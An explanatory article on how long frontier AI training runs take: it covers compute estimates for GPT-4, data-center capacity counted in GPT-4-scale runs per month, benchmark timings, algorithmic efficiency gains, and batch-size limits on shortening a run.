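# How falling training times for frontier-scale AI models affect the pace of AI development

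## What determines how long a training run takes?

A training run is the computation that turns a large body of data into a working AI model. Its length depends on how much arithmetic it requires and how fast the hardware does that arithmetic. OpenAI's training run for GPT-4, in 2022, took about three months. AI companies have since built much larger clusters of much faster chips, which can complete a run of the same size in far less time. The largest runs have still become longer, because the amount of arithmetic in them has grown faster than the speed of the hardware.

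### Pretraining and post-training

A large language model such as GPT-4 is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out as random values, so the first outputs are meaningless. In *pretraining*, the developer's software runs the model over a huge collection of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens. At each point the model predicts the next token. The software measures how far off the predictions were and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts.

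The pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. The developer then refines it in *post-training*, for instance by training it on well-chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pretraining on next-token prediction, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

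Post-training used to need a lot of human labor and very little computation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends in AI, most language models used about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training. That began to change around September 2024, when researchers found effective ways to spend more computation on training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. Pretraining time is therefore a good approximation of total training time for GPT-4, but it may not be for recent models.

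### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, because this count does not depend on the machine. The number of days does, since a bigger cluster can finish the same run in fewer. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is one FLOP, short for floating-point operation ("floating-point" is the usual way computers store numbers with fractions). FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second.

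A developer can work out the total before the run starts. For each token that passes through the model, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, or four FLOP. The total is therefore about

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where only the parameters that the model actually uses on each token count. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for companies that have to estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act, works through the case of a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The product is 7.5e22 FLOP, that is, 75 followed by 21 zeros. The rule is crude, but it holds up well. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research center, tested it on Llama 3.1 405B,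 a large model from Meta. The short formula gave 3.8e25 FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06e25, a difference of about 6%.

The outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 2.1e25 FLOP, some 280 times the size of the Commission's small example.

### From size to time

Once the size of a run is known, its length follows from a division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

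The Commission's guidelines rearrange the same relation so that a company can calculate the size of a run from the hardware used and the run's duration. Erben and colleagues report that estimates based on hardware usually agree with those based on the model's design, and differ by at most a factor of two.

Most chips used for large training runs are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Its A100 was the standard chip for these runs in 2022, and the H100 succeeded it.

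Peak speed is the rate on the manufacturer's data sheet, and it depends on *precision*, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number during training. With fewer bits, the chip has less data to move and simpler arithmetic to do. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. But fewer bits also make the numbers coarser, so rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. In 2025, Erben and colleagues still described 16 bits as the industry standard, "at least publicly", with 8 bits showing promise.

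Numerical precision doesn't change a training run's FLOP count. The Commission tells companies to count every operation equally, whatever the number of bits, and Epoch AI's methods page, *Estimation*, follows the same rule. Switching from 16 to 8 bits therefore counts as using faster hardware, with no change in the size of the run.

Because clusters now mix many kinds of chip, analysts often convert chip counts into *H100-equivalents*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the conversion on peak 8-bit speed. Nvidia's later GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, counts as about 0.66. The unit is convenient, but it doesn't account for a chip's memory or its connections to other chips.

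*Utilization* is the share of peak speed that the run uses. It is always well below 100%, partly because chips wait for data to arrive from memory or for another chip to finish an earlier step. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) also cite power limits, unreliable links, slow machines that hold up the rest, and inefficient software. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, and Epoch AI puts it at 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips. For the formula to give calendar time (often called wall-clock time), utilization has to be an average over the whole run, including the hours when a fault has stopped it.

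### The case of GPT-4

Suppose that OpenAI used 25,000 A100s. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster had a peak speed of 7.8e18 FLOP/s. At 33% utilization, it performed about 2.6e18 training operations per second. At that rate, 2.1e25 operations take about 8.2 million seconds, or 95 days.

OpenAI has never published any of these figures about the run. Its technical report omits the hardware and the training compute, citing competition and safety. The chip count goes back to SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry. For the figure of about 25,000 A100s, Erben and colleagues cite the SemiAnalysis article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* by Patel and Wong (2023), who wrote that they had gathered information on GPT-4 "from many sources". *GPT-4 Tokens*, an anonymous web page that repeats leaked details, gives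 2.15e25 FLOP, 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days, and a utilization of 32% to 36%. It attributes the low utilization partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart the run from saved copies. A year after the first SemiAnalysis article, Patel and Nishball, also writing for SemiAnalysis, gave the same training compute and duration but only about 20,000 chips.

At peak speed, 25,000 A100s would perform between 6.1e25 and 6.7e25 operations in 90 to 100 days. The reported total of 2.15e25 is 32% to 35% of that, almost exactly the utilization in the leak. This match does not confirm the numbers, because whoever compiled the list may have calculated the utilization from the other figures. With 20,000 chips, the same calculation gives 40% to 44%, which is also believable, so the arithmetic does not show which chip count is right.

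Epoch AI places its estimate of GPT-4's training compute in its least certain class, "Speculative", because it rests on secondhand reports about hardware and duration. The nominal 90% interval for that class runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate. This looks too wide for GPT-4, since a run at the top of the interval would have kept 25,000 A100s busy for about eight years at one-third utilization. If the hardware reports are even roughly right, the estimate could be off substantially, but hardly by a factor of ten. Any error would also cancel out when comparing training times on two clusters, since both would run the same computation.

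By this formula, doubling the number of chips to 50,000 at the same utilization shortens the run from 95 days to 47. If utilization on the original cluster falls from a third to a quarter, the run lengthens to about 125 days. Erben and colleagues give a utilization range of 20% to 60%, and on that cluster the run would take 156 days at the low end and 52 at the high end.

Lower precision speeds up training, but by a little less than it raises a chip's peak speed. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so this example uses 25,000 H100s. At 16 bits and 40% utilization, they would need about 25 days for a run of GPT-4's size. Switching to 8 bits doubles the peak speed, which ought to cut the run to about 12 days. But slower parts of the system, such as memory and networking, do not automatically speed up with the arithmetic. Patel and Nishball reported that the best utilization on very large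 models was 35% at 8 bits, against 40% at 16 bits, which makes 14 days a more realistic estimate.

These gains multiply. In mid-2024 Patel and Nishball calculated that 100,000 H100s working at 8 bits could train GPT-4 in four days. That cluster would have four times as many chips as the original run, each about three times as fast at equal precision, and halving the number of bits would double the speed again. According to the formula, training time would keep shrinking toward zero as the cluster grew, but practical obstacles prevent this.

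### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People who say that training has become faster or slower may have any of three quantities in mind.

- **The time to repeat a run of fixed size.** Here the total FLOP stays put, for example at GPT-4's 2.1e25, and the time falls whenever hardware improves or a cluster grows.
- **The length of the largest runs of the day.** Here the total FLOP changes too. If developers enlarge their runs faster than they speed up their clusters, the largest runs take longer.
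- **The number of runs a lab can complete in a given period.** This is the amount of arithmetic the lab's chips can get through in that period, divided by the size of one run. It depends heavily on which size one picks.

Training runs can get longer even as hardware gets faster. Suppose a lab spends 100 days training its largest model on its entire cluster. Two years later, its cluster is ten times as fast, but its next model needs 15 times as many operations. Training that model on the entire cluster would take 150 days.

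| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the cluster | 1 | 10 |
| Size of the largest run | 1 | 15 |
| Time to repeat the original run | 100 days | 10 days |
| Length of the largest run | 100 days | 150 days |
| Runs of the original size per 30 days | 0.3 | 3 |
| Runs of the largest size per 30 days | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Whether training at this lab has become faster depends on which runs are compared. A run of the old size now takes a tenth as long as it did, but a run at the lab's current frontier takes 50% longer than its earlier frontier runs. In a given period, the lab can therefore complete ten times as many runs of the old size, but fewer frontier runs than before.

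OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on a cluster perhaps five to thirteen times as fast as the one it used for GPT-4, but the run was probably no shorter. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit precision and one-third utilization, a cluster of that size could have repeated the GPT-4 run in 7 to 19 days.

The number of training runs a data center can complete in a month doesn't show how long each run takes, because runs can proceed in parallel. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, put the capacity of the largest site of late 2025 at 23 such runs a month. Dividing 30 days by 23 gives 31 hours, but that would be the length of a run only if the runs took place one after another, each using the whole site. Lee counted parallel runs, each on its own share of the chips, and a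 run on a small share of a site can take weeks.

In theory, a lab can train the same number of models in a given period whether it runs them side by side or one after another, but running them one after another produces some results sooner. In the example above, the faster cluster can complete three runs of the original size in 30 days. All three finish on day 30 if the lab runs them side by side. If it runs them one after another, they finish on days 10, 20 and 30, and the lab can use the first result to decide how to set up the second run.

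## How quickly could a GPT-4-scale model be trained today?

Training time depends on how many chips a single run can use at once. A GPT-4-scale run would take roughly three to five weeks on 8,192 of Nvidia's recent chips, the number used in the fastest large-model entries to the industry's main speed test in June 2026. The formula gives eight to twelve hours with every chip in the largest data center of late 2026, but physical limits on a single run make it doubtful that one run could keep the entire site busy. Most published estimates instead give the number of such runs a site could complete in a month.

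### The estimate of 23 runs a month

Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville, Georgia, was the largest known AI data center at the start of December 2025, and OpenAI probably uses it. By Lee's count, it could complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original run took. Lee expected Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) was building in Memphis, to handle more than twice as many by the end of 2026. The forecast for Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin was over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

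Lee compared estimates of GPT-4's training compute and duration with each site's computing power, assuming 16-bit precision to match OpenAI's original setup. The figures are the number of training runs that could happen in parallel, so they don't show how long a single run would take.

The figure is easy to reproduce. In October 2025 the Atlanta site had about 370,000 H100-equivalents. At 989 teraFLOP/s each, the 16-bit peak of an H100, they add up to 3.7e20 FLOP/s. Thirty days at that speed would yield 9.5e26 operations, enough for 45 runs of 2.1e25 FLOP. No cluster runs at its peak, so the 45 has to come down:

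- at one-half utilization, the site completes about 23 runs a month;
- at one-third, it completes about 15.

This breakdown is a reconstruction, not Lee's own working, but it suggests that the published figure corresponds to a utilization of about one half. A comparison with the original cluster supports this estimate. The Atlanta site had about 47 times the 16-bit peak speed of 25,000 A100s. At the utilization OpenAI achieved in 2022, the site would complete about 47 runs in the time the original took. Completing 70 would require about one and a half times that utilization.

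Utilization of 50% is possible but optimistic, since it is the top of the range that Epoch AI gives for large runs. The best figure Patel and Nishball reported for very large models at 16 bits was 40%, at which the site would complete 18 runs a month. Training at 8 bits would raise that to about 32, even at the 35% utilization that Patel and Nishball reported for it.

The other inputs matter less. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* rounds GPT-4's training compute to 2e25 FLOP, which would raise the count by 5%. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now puts the site's capacity in October 2025 at 388,000 H100-equivalents, which adds another 5%. "More than 20" is a fair rough figure for the site, but anything from 15 to 32 is defensible, depending on how well the chips work together and how many bits they use per number.

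### The largest site since 2024

Fairwater Atlanta held the record for about ten weeks. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site doubled every seven months from August 2024 on, or grew 3.3 times a year. The table lists the record holders and how many GPT-4-scale training runs each could complete in a month, calculated as above at 16-bit precision. The last two rows come from later Epoch updates on Colossus 2.

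| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Runs a month at one-half utilization | Runs a month at one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 5 | 3 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 6 | 4 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 12 | 8 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 18 | 12 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 23 | 15 |
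| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 29 | 19 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | 30 | 20 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 | 42 | 28 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 46 | 31 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 68 | 45 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 90 | 60 |

The latest value comes from the front page of Epoch AI's data center database, which lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second with 1,019,000. The Colossus 2 figure is very recent. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed 946 megawatts of power for the site's computing equipment, while the front page now lists 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives November 23 as the date of the database's last update. The new figure is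 close to the trend that Epoch fitted to the records up to May 2026, which reaches about 1.4 million in late November.

The largest site can now complete 60 to 90 GPT-4-scale runs a month, about four times as many as the largest site of October 2025.

Companies rarely publish the computing capacity of their sites, so Epoch estimates most of them from satellite images. It works out from the cooling equipment how much power a site can handle, then converts power to computing capacity using the efficiency of the chips the company is likely to have bought. Epoch expects the true capacity of a record-holding site to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate about 80% of the time. It has better evidence for Colossus 2, because SpaceX listed the chips in a stock market filing: about 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster, 110,000 GB300s in the second, and at least 220,000 more GB300s in the next expansion.

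The growth rate, which Epoch fitted to ten data points, is less certain than the latest value. When Epoch varied the points at random within their margins of error, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. The growth reflects both better chips and bigger sites. The record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, so the record-holding sites must also have been getting more computation out of each watt.

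A site's monthly count is an upper limit on what its owner could do with it. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor, and companies also use these sites to serve customers. Epoch estimates that such data centers use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. However, the big labs all use several sites, so a lab's whole fleet could do far more than the count for one site indicates.

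### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

Colossus 2 has passed Lee's mark of 46 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, which is double Atlanta's capacity. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, 556,000 in April 2026 and 1,112,000 in June. At 50% utilization, that is enough for 17, 34 and 68 runs a month, respectively. The expansion to 1,475,000 raised capacity to 90 runs a month.

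A more precise forecast was nearly as accurate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is within about 5% of the current estimate. The forecast was less accurate on timing, as Epoch expected the site to pass one gigawatt of total power, including cooling and other overhead, in February 2026. In April its computing equipment could draw only 490 megawatts, or about 640 with the usual overhead. The site seems to have passed a gigawatt with the June expansion, four months late, which is a small delay for a building project of this size.

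In the same forecast, Epoch expected Microsoft to complete the Wisconsin site by September 2027, with 5 million H100-equivalents. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the site would reach 3.3 gigawatts in late 2027, but cautioned that its estimates for this site were more speculative than those for the others. Lee's 225 runs a month would take about 3.7 million H100-equivalents at 50% utilization, which is less than the forecast for the finished site.

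The first stage arrived in April 2026, a month late. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, the site now has 446,000 H100-equivalents, and a second building should bring it to 889,000 in February 2027. But satellite images from May 2026 showed that Microsoft had replaced the groundwork for its original design with groundwork for nine new buildings. Epoch assumes construction will take two years from that point, which delays the increase to 4.5 million until May 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin would therefore have capacity for about 54 runs a month at the end of 2027, a quarter of Lee's forecast.

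Another site may come close to 225 runs a month by then. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected 3.5 million H100-equivalents for a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027, and 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion at the start of 2028, enough for about 214 and 226 runs a month. Epoch's researchers say future sites are more likely to be late than early, and the Wisconsin case supports this. The 2025 forecasts were accurate for a site where construction was well advanced but wrong for one where most of the buildings were only planned.

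### Timed runs on a fixed task

All of these counts are calculated, and the best public source of measured training speeds is MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Each entrant trains a specified model until it reaches a specified quality, then reports how many chips it used and how many minutes the training took. One of the models is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose full training took 3.8e25 FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-4's training.

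In the November 2025 results, NVIDIA reported a time of 10 minutes for this model on 5,120 of its Blackwell chips. In June 2026, Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, cut this to 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s, which are also Blackwell chips. The GB200s filled 128 racks, according to a Microsoft post by azinheidarshenas (2026), *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark*.

Azure used 1.6 times as many chips as the first run but finished only 1.41 times as fast. It therefore took about 57,900 chip-minutes to complete the same task, 13% more than the first run's 51,200. The loss of efficiency from using more chips is probably larger than 13%, because Azure could draw on seven months of software improvements. NVIDIA reports, for example, that software changes alone raised the training speed of its GB300 chip on another model, DeepSeek-V3, by 27% in three months.

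A cleaner test changes only the number of chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, ran such a test by training DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) reports the results. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only a fraction of its 671 billion parameters on each token.

| Chips | Minutes | Speed-up from doubling the chips | Chip-minutes |
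|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | | 11,300 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79 | 12,700 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.53 | 16,500 |

Four times the chips gave 2.7 times the speed, so CoreWeave's description of this as "near-linear scaling" is generous. The second doubling helped much less than the first, and a proportional speed-up would have cut the time to 1.39 minutes. A two-minute run may exaggerate the problem, since any fixed delay takes up a large share of the time. A run of several weeks might lose less. Some loss is still to be expected, because as more chips share a job, each does less arithmetic between exchanges of data with the others.

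The benchmark covers only a tiny part of the training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, so companies cannot yet train one in seven minutes. Even if all 8,192 chips had run at their full 8-bit speed for the whole 7.07 minutes, they would have performed only 1.7e22 operations, less than one two-thousandth of what Meta used to train the model. With 4-bit arithmetic at twice that speed, the share would still be less than a thousandth. NVIDIA encourages readers to mistake the benchmark time for the full training time when it writes that companies can compress "standard multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours".

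The same 8,192 GB200s, equivalent to about 20,700 H100s, would finish a GPT-4-scale run in 24 days at half their peak 16-bit speed, or 36 days at one-third. NVIDIA's measurements on DeepSeek-V3 suggest that lower precision could shorten the run. After the software changes, each GB300 sustained 1,648 teraFLOP/s, mostly with 8-bit numbers. If 8,192 GB300s sustained that speed on a model like GPT-4, the run would take 18 days.

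That speed is about a third of the chip's 8-bit peak. If all of Colossus 2 ran at that fraction of its peak, it could complete nearly 120 GPT-4-scale runs a month, compared with 60 to 90 in the 16-bit calculation. Lee counts at 16 bits, which is right for a comparison with 2022 but probably understates what a lab could do today.

### GPT-4's size and GPT-4's ability

Few developers would want to repeat the GPT-4 run exactly, because they could now match the original model with far fewer than 2.1e25 operations. Since 2022, researchers have found better model designs, better methods for updating the parameters, and better ways to select training data.

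Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. Compounded over four years, that range becomes enormous:

| Yearly improvement | Reduction after four years | FLOP for GPT-4's ability | Time on 8,192 GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 16× | 1.3e24 | 36 hours |
| 3× | 81× | 2.6e23 | 7 hours |
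| 6× | 1,296× | 1.6e22 | 26 minutes |

The times assume 16-bit precision and 50% utilization, as does the 24-day figure above. They are rough illustrations, and the last row especially is not a prediction. The yearly rate is an average over many models and methods, and it may not apply equally to every ability or model size. But even at the slow end of the range, improved methods would have cut the time on this cluster from more than three weeks to a day and a half. Better methods matter at least as much as the growth of data centers for how soon a lab can produce a model of a given quality.

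It would help to see this progress measured directly, with the hardware held constant. One public contest comes close.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, named after a compact open-source program for training small language models, is a contest to train a model as fast as possible on a single machine with eight H100s. The model must predict text about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as measured by *loss*, a number that falls as predictions improve. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports that the record fell from 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024 to 214 seconds by January 2025 and 39.9 seconds by October 2026.

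Training on the same eight chips became 68 times as fast in under two and a half years. It sped up nearly 13-fold in the first eight months, then 5.4-fold over the next 21 months, or about 2.6-fold a year. This later rate is within Epoch's range for the field as a whole.

Most of the steps since January 2025 have saved a percent or two. Only four saved more than 5%, and three of those involved moving more of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers. Lower precision saves time without reducing the number of operations. So does a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use for training, which in one case took 2.4% off the record by itself. The contest measures time, so its gains combine better methods with better use of the hardware. The fall in FLOP, which matters for the comparison with Epoch's estimate, must have been smaller than the fall in seconds.

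Brunborg does not say which of the listed times the contest's organizers have confirmed. The many small improvements that brought the time down to 67.6 seconds look reliable, since so many contestants built on each other's code, and the list shows that an existing record was at one point timed again under new conditions. A single entry then cut the time by 41%, to 39.9 seconds, by combining half a dozen changes, including a table with 84.6 million rows indexed by short sequences of tokens.

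On October 28, 2026, Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional cut than all the others since January 2025 put together. Unlike the earlier cuts, it came from using the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a second lookup table. The table records which tokens follow each short sequence in a collection of 37 billion tokens. During training and testing, the model receives the most common continuations as hints, and it learns how much weight to give them.

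The hints work extremely well on text that appears somewhere in the collection. On a few test passages from works such as *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, close to perfect prediction. But most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

This clever result changes the task. Earlier contestants had to match GPT-2's prediction performance with the model alone. Brunborg combines a model with a searchable record of the training text, and the model would do worse without that record. The 39.9-second result is therefore the better end point for measuring how fast a model of fixed quality can learn. The 6.7-second result shows how much of GPT-2's skill at prediction a lookup table can replace.

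More generally, many of the contest's tricks probably won't work at GPT-4 scale. Eight H100s can perform at most 6.3e17 8-bit operations in 39.9 seconds, and a GPT-4-scale run is more than 30 million times as large. A lookup table helps a small model a great deal because the model has little room to store rare phrases, whereas a large model may have learned them already. Saving half a second counts as progress in a run that lasts less than a minute, but it is negligible over several weeks. Contestants also tune their settings for one model, one dataset and one target, and they can use methods that would become unstable in a longer run.

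Magic, a company that builds AI models for programming, reports in *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. Its researchers had tried to use the speedruns as a quick test of new ideas. Their first attempts to scale up kept failing in various ways, and no efficiency gains held until they worked out rules for adjusting the settings as the model grew.

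Once they had those rules, though, the gains were large. Magic reports that its method needs about one-fiftieth as many operations as DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest openly available models, to predict held-out text equally well. The training run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro used about half as much computation as training GPT-3, GPT-4's 2020 predecessor, and cost around $500,000. The company credits tens of changes to the design, the training procedure and the data, whose effects multiply.

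The factor of 50 depends on what the model has to predict. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the advantage is 48-fold on private code, 127-fold on worked solutions to math problems and 21-fold on math papers. Magic chose training data that favored programming and AI research over subjects like local news, so some of the advantage comes from that choice. Predicting text well is also only part of what makes a model useful.

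Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same comparison with GPT-4, because the company has never released the pretrained model. But Magic's run used half of GPT-3's computation, or less than a hundredth of GPT-4's. The 8,192-chip cluster that would need 24 days to repeat the GPT-4 run could complete Magic's in four or five hours.

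## Why can a single run not be shortened without limit?

A training run is a long series of updates to the model's parameters, and each update starts from the result of the one before. Extra chips can speed up each update, and processing more tokens per update can reduce the number of updates needed, but both have diminishing returns. A run of GPT-4's size on H100s probably starts to lose efficiency when shortened to about three days. With 4 million tokens per update, no number of chips could bring it below about two hours.

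### Updates have to happen in order

Each update uses one *batch* of text, often several million tokens. The training software uses the model's errors on the batch to calculate the *gradient*, which shows how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly up or down. The software cannot calculate the next batch's gradient until this update is finished, because that gradient depends on the parameters the update produces.

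OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so this example uses a simplified stand-in with 420 billion parameters. The model uses all of them on every token (a "dense" model) and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Training therefore takes 8.4 trillion tokens and 2.1e25 FLOP. With 4 million tokens per batch, the run consists of 2.1 million updates. Over 95 days, that is one update every 3.9 seconds.

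Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, describe how developers spread a single update over many chips:

- In *data parallelism*, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process their own share of the batch. The groups then combine their gradients over the network, so that every copy makes the same update.
- In *tensor parallelism*, several chips divide the arithmetic within one layer of the model. They have to exchange partial results at every layer.
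- In *pipeline parallelism*, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along, as on an assembly line.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a fourth method, which places the model's separate "experts" on different chips. Large runs usually combine several methods.

Every way of splitting a run across more chips cuts the work into smaller pieces, which use each chip less efficiently. In the time an H100 takes to fetch one byte from memory, it can do about 300 multiplications and 300 additions on 8-bit numbers, so it stays busy only if it uses each byte many times. When it multiplies two square tables of numbers, each table needs roughly 900 rows and columns to keep it busy. With smaller tables, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time. Smaller pieces also leave each chip with less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data over the network.

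Pipelines also lose time while they fill and empty. With eight groups of chips in a row and a batch cut into eight pieces, a simple pipeline leaves each group idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces this to 18% but makes each piece smaller. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of the idle time if the batch is large enough to be cut into enough pieces.

### The limit on batch size

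A bigger batch gives the chips more work to share and lets the software get through the data in fewer updates. The second benefit runs out because the gradient from one batch is an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll. If the sample is small, doubling it makes the estimate much better, so the software can safely make a larger adjustment. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic for each update but barely improves the update.

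McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed the trade-off as

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates the model needs to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of training examples (for a language model, tokens) it processes in doing so. Smin is the fewest updates that could reach that level, using enormous batches, and Emin is the fewest examples that could, using tiny batches. The *critical batch size* is Emin divided by Smin. At that size, the run takes twice the minimum number of both updates and examples.

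Suppose that 4 million tokens is the critical batch size for the GPT-4 stand-in. The formula then gives these ways of reaching the same performance:

| Batch size in tokens | Updates | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.25 million | 5.25 trillion | 1.3e25 |
| 4 million | 2.1 million | 8.4 trillion | 2.1e25 |
| 16 million | 1.31 million | 21 trillion | 5.3e25 |
| 64 million | 1.12 million | 71 trillion | 1.8e26 |

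Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 4 million tokens cuts the number of updates by 60% and requires 60% more computation. Going from 16 million to 64 million cuts updates by only 15% and multiplies the computation by 3.4. Even with unlimited chips, the run would need 1.05 million updates, half the number required at the critical batch size.

The derivation rests on what McCandlish and colleagues call "many unfounded assumptions", but when they measured the noise in the gradients on eight tasks, from recognizing handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. They also found that the noise grows as the model improves, because an accurate model's remaining errors give a fainter signal. A developer can therefore use bigger batches late in a run than at the start.

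### What later measurements found

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured directly how the critical batch size grows during training. The team, at the Allen Institute for AI, took copies of its OLMo language models saved at various points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. It looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. This critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The noise measure from 2018 underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude.

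The team then trained a 1-billion-parameter model in three ways. One run used a batch of 1,024 documents throughout, another used 4,096 throughout, and the third started at 1,024 and doubled the batch twice, after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens.

| Batch size | Updates saved | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 documents | | 2.5486 |
| Growing from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 documents | 75% | 2.5506 |

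The growing batch saved 43% of the updates and slightly improved the loss. The constant large batch saved far more, and its loss was only 0.002 worse than the small batch's, which a lab in a hurry might well accept. But on a set of question-answering tasks, the small-batch run did best and the large-batch run worst, so loss alone isn't enough to compare the runs.

*Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) presents another way to use a growing batch. Developers normally reduce the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment, as training proceeds. Whenever the usual schedule would halve it, the Seesaw method divides it by only 1.4 and doubles the batch. On models of 150 to 600 million parameters, this cut the number of updates by about 36%, close to the method's theoretical maximum, with no extra computation and almost no change in loss. When training started with batches well above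 the critical size, Seesaw did worse than the ordinary schedule.

A bigger batch can reduce the number of updates a run needs, but it saves calendar time only if the lab has enough chips to process it as quickly as a small one.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found an exception to the 2018 formula, under which a bigger batch always needs more data to reach the same loss. With a now-common schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run, bigger batches needed more data early on but less once the loss was low enough. These experiments used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may explain part of the effect, since small batches then leave more noise in the late updates. Still, raising the batch in steps from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower loss than keeping it at 4 million.

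Batch size can have little effect on loss within a certain range. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 10.4 billion training tokens, the best loss stayed within 0.004 for batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The largest batch needed about 5,000 updates and the smallest about 40,000.

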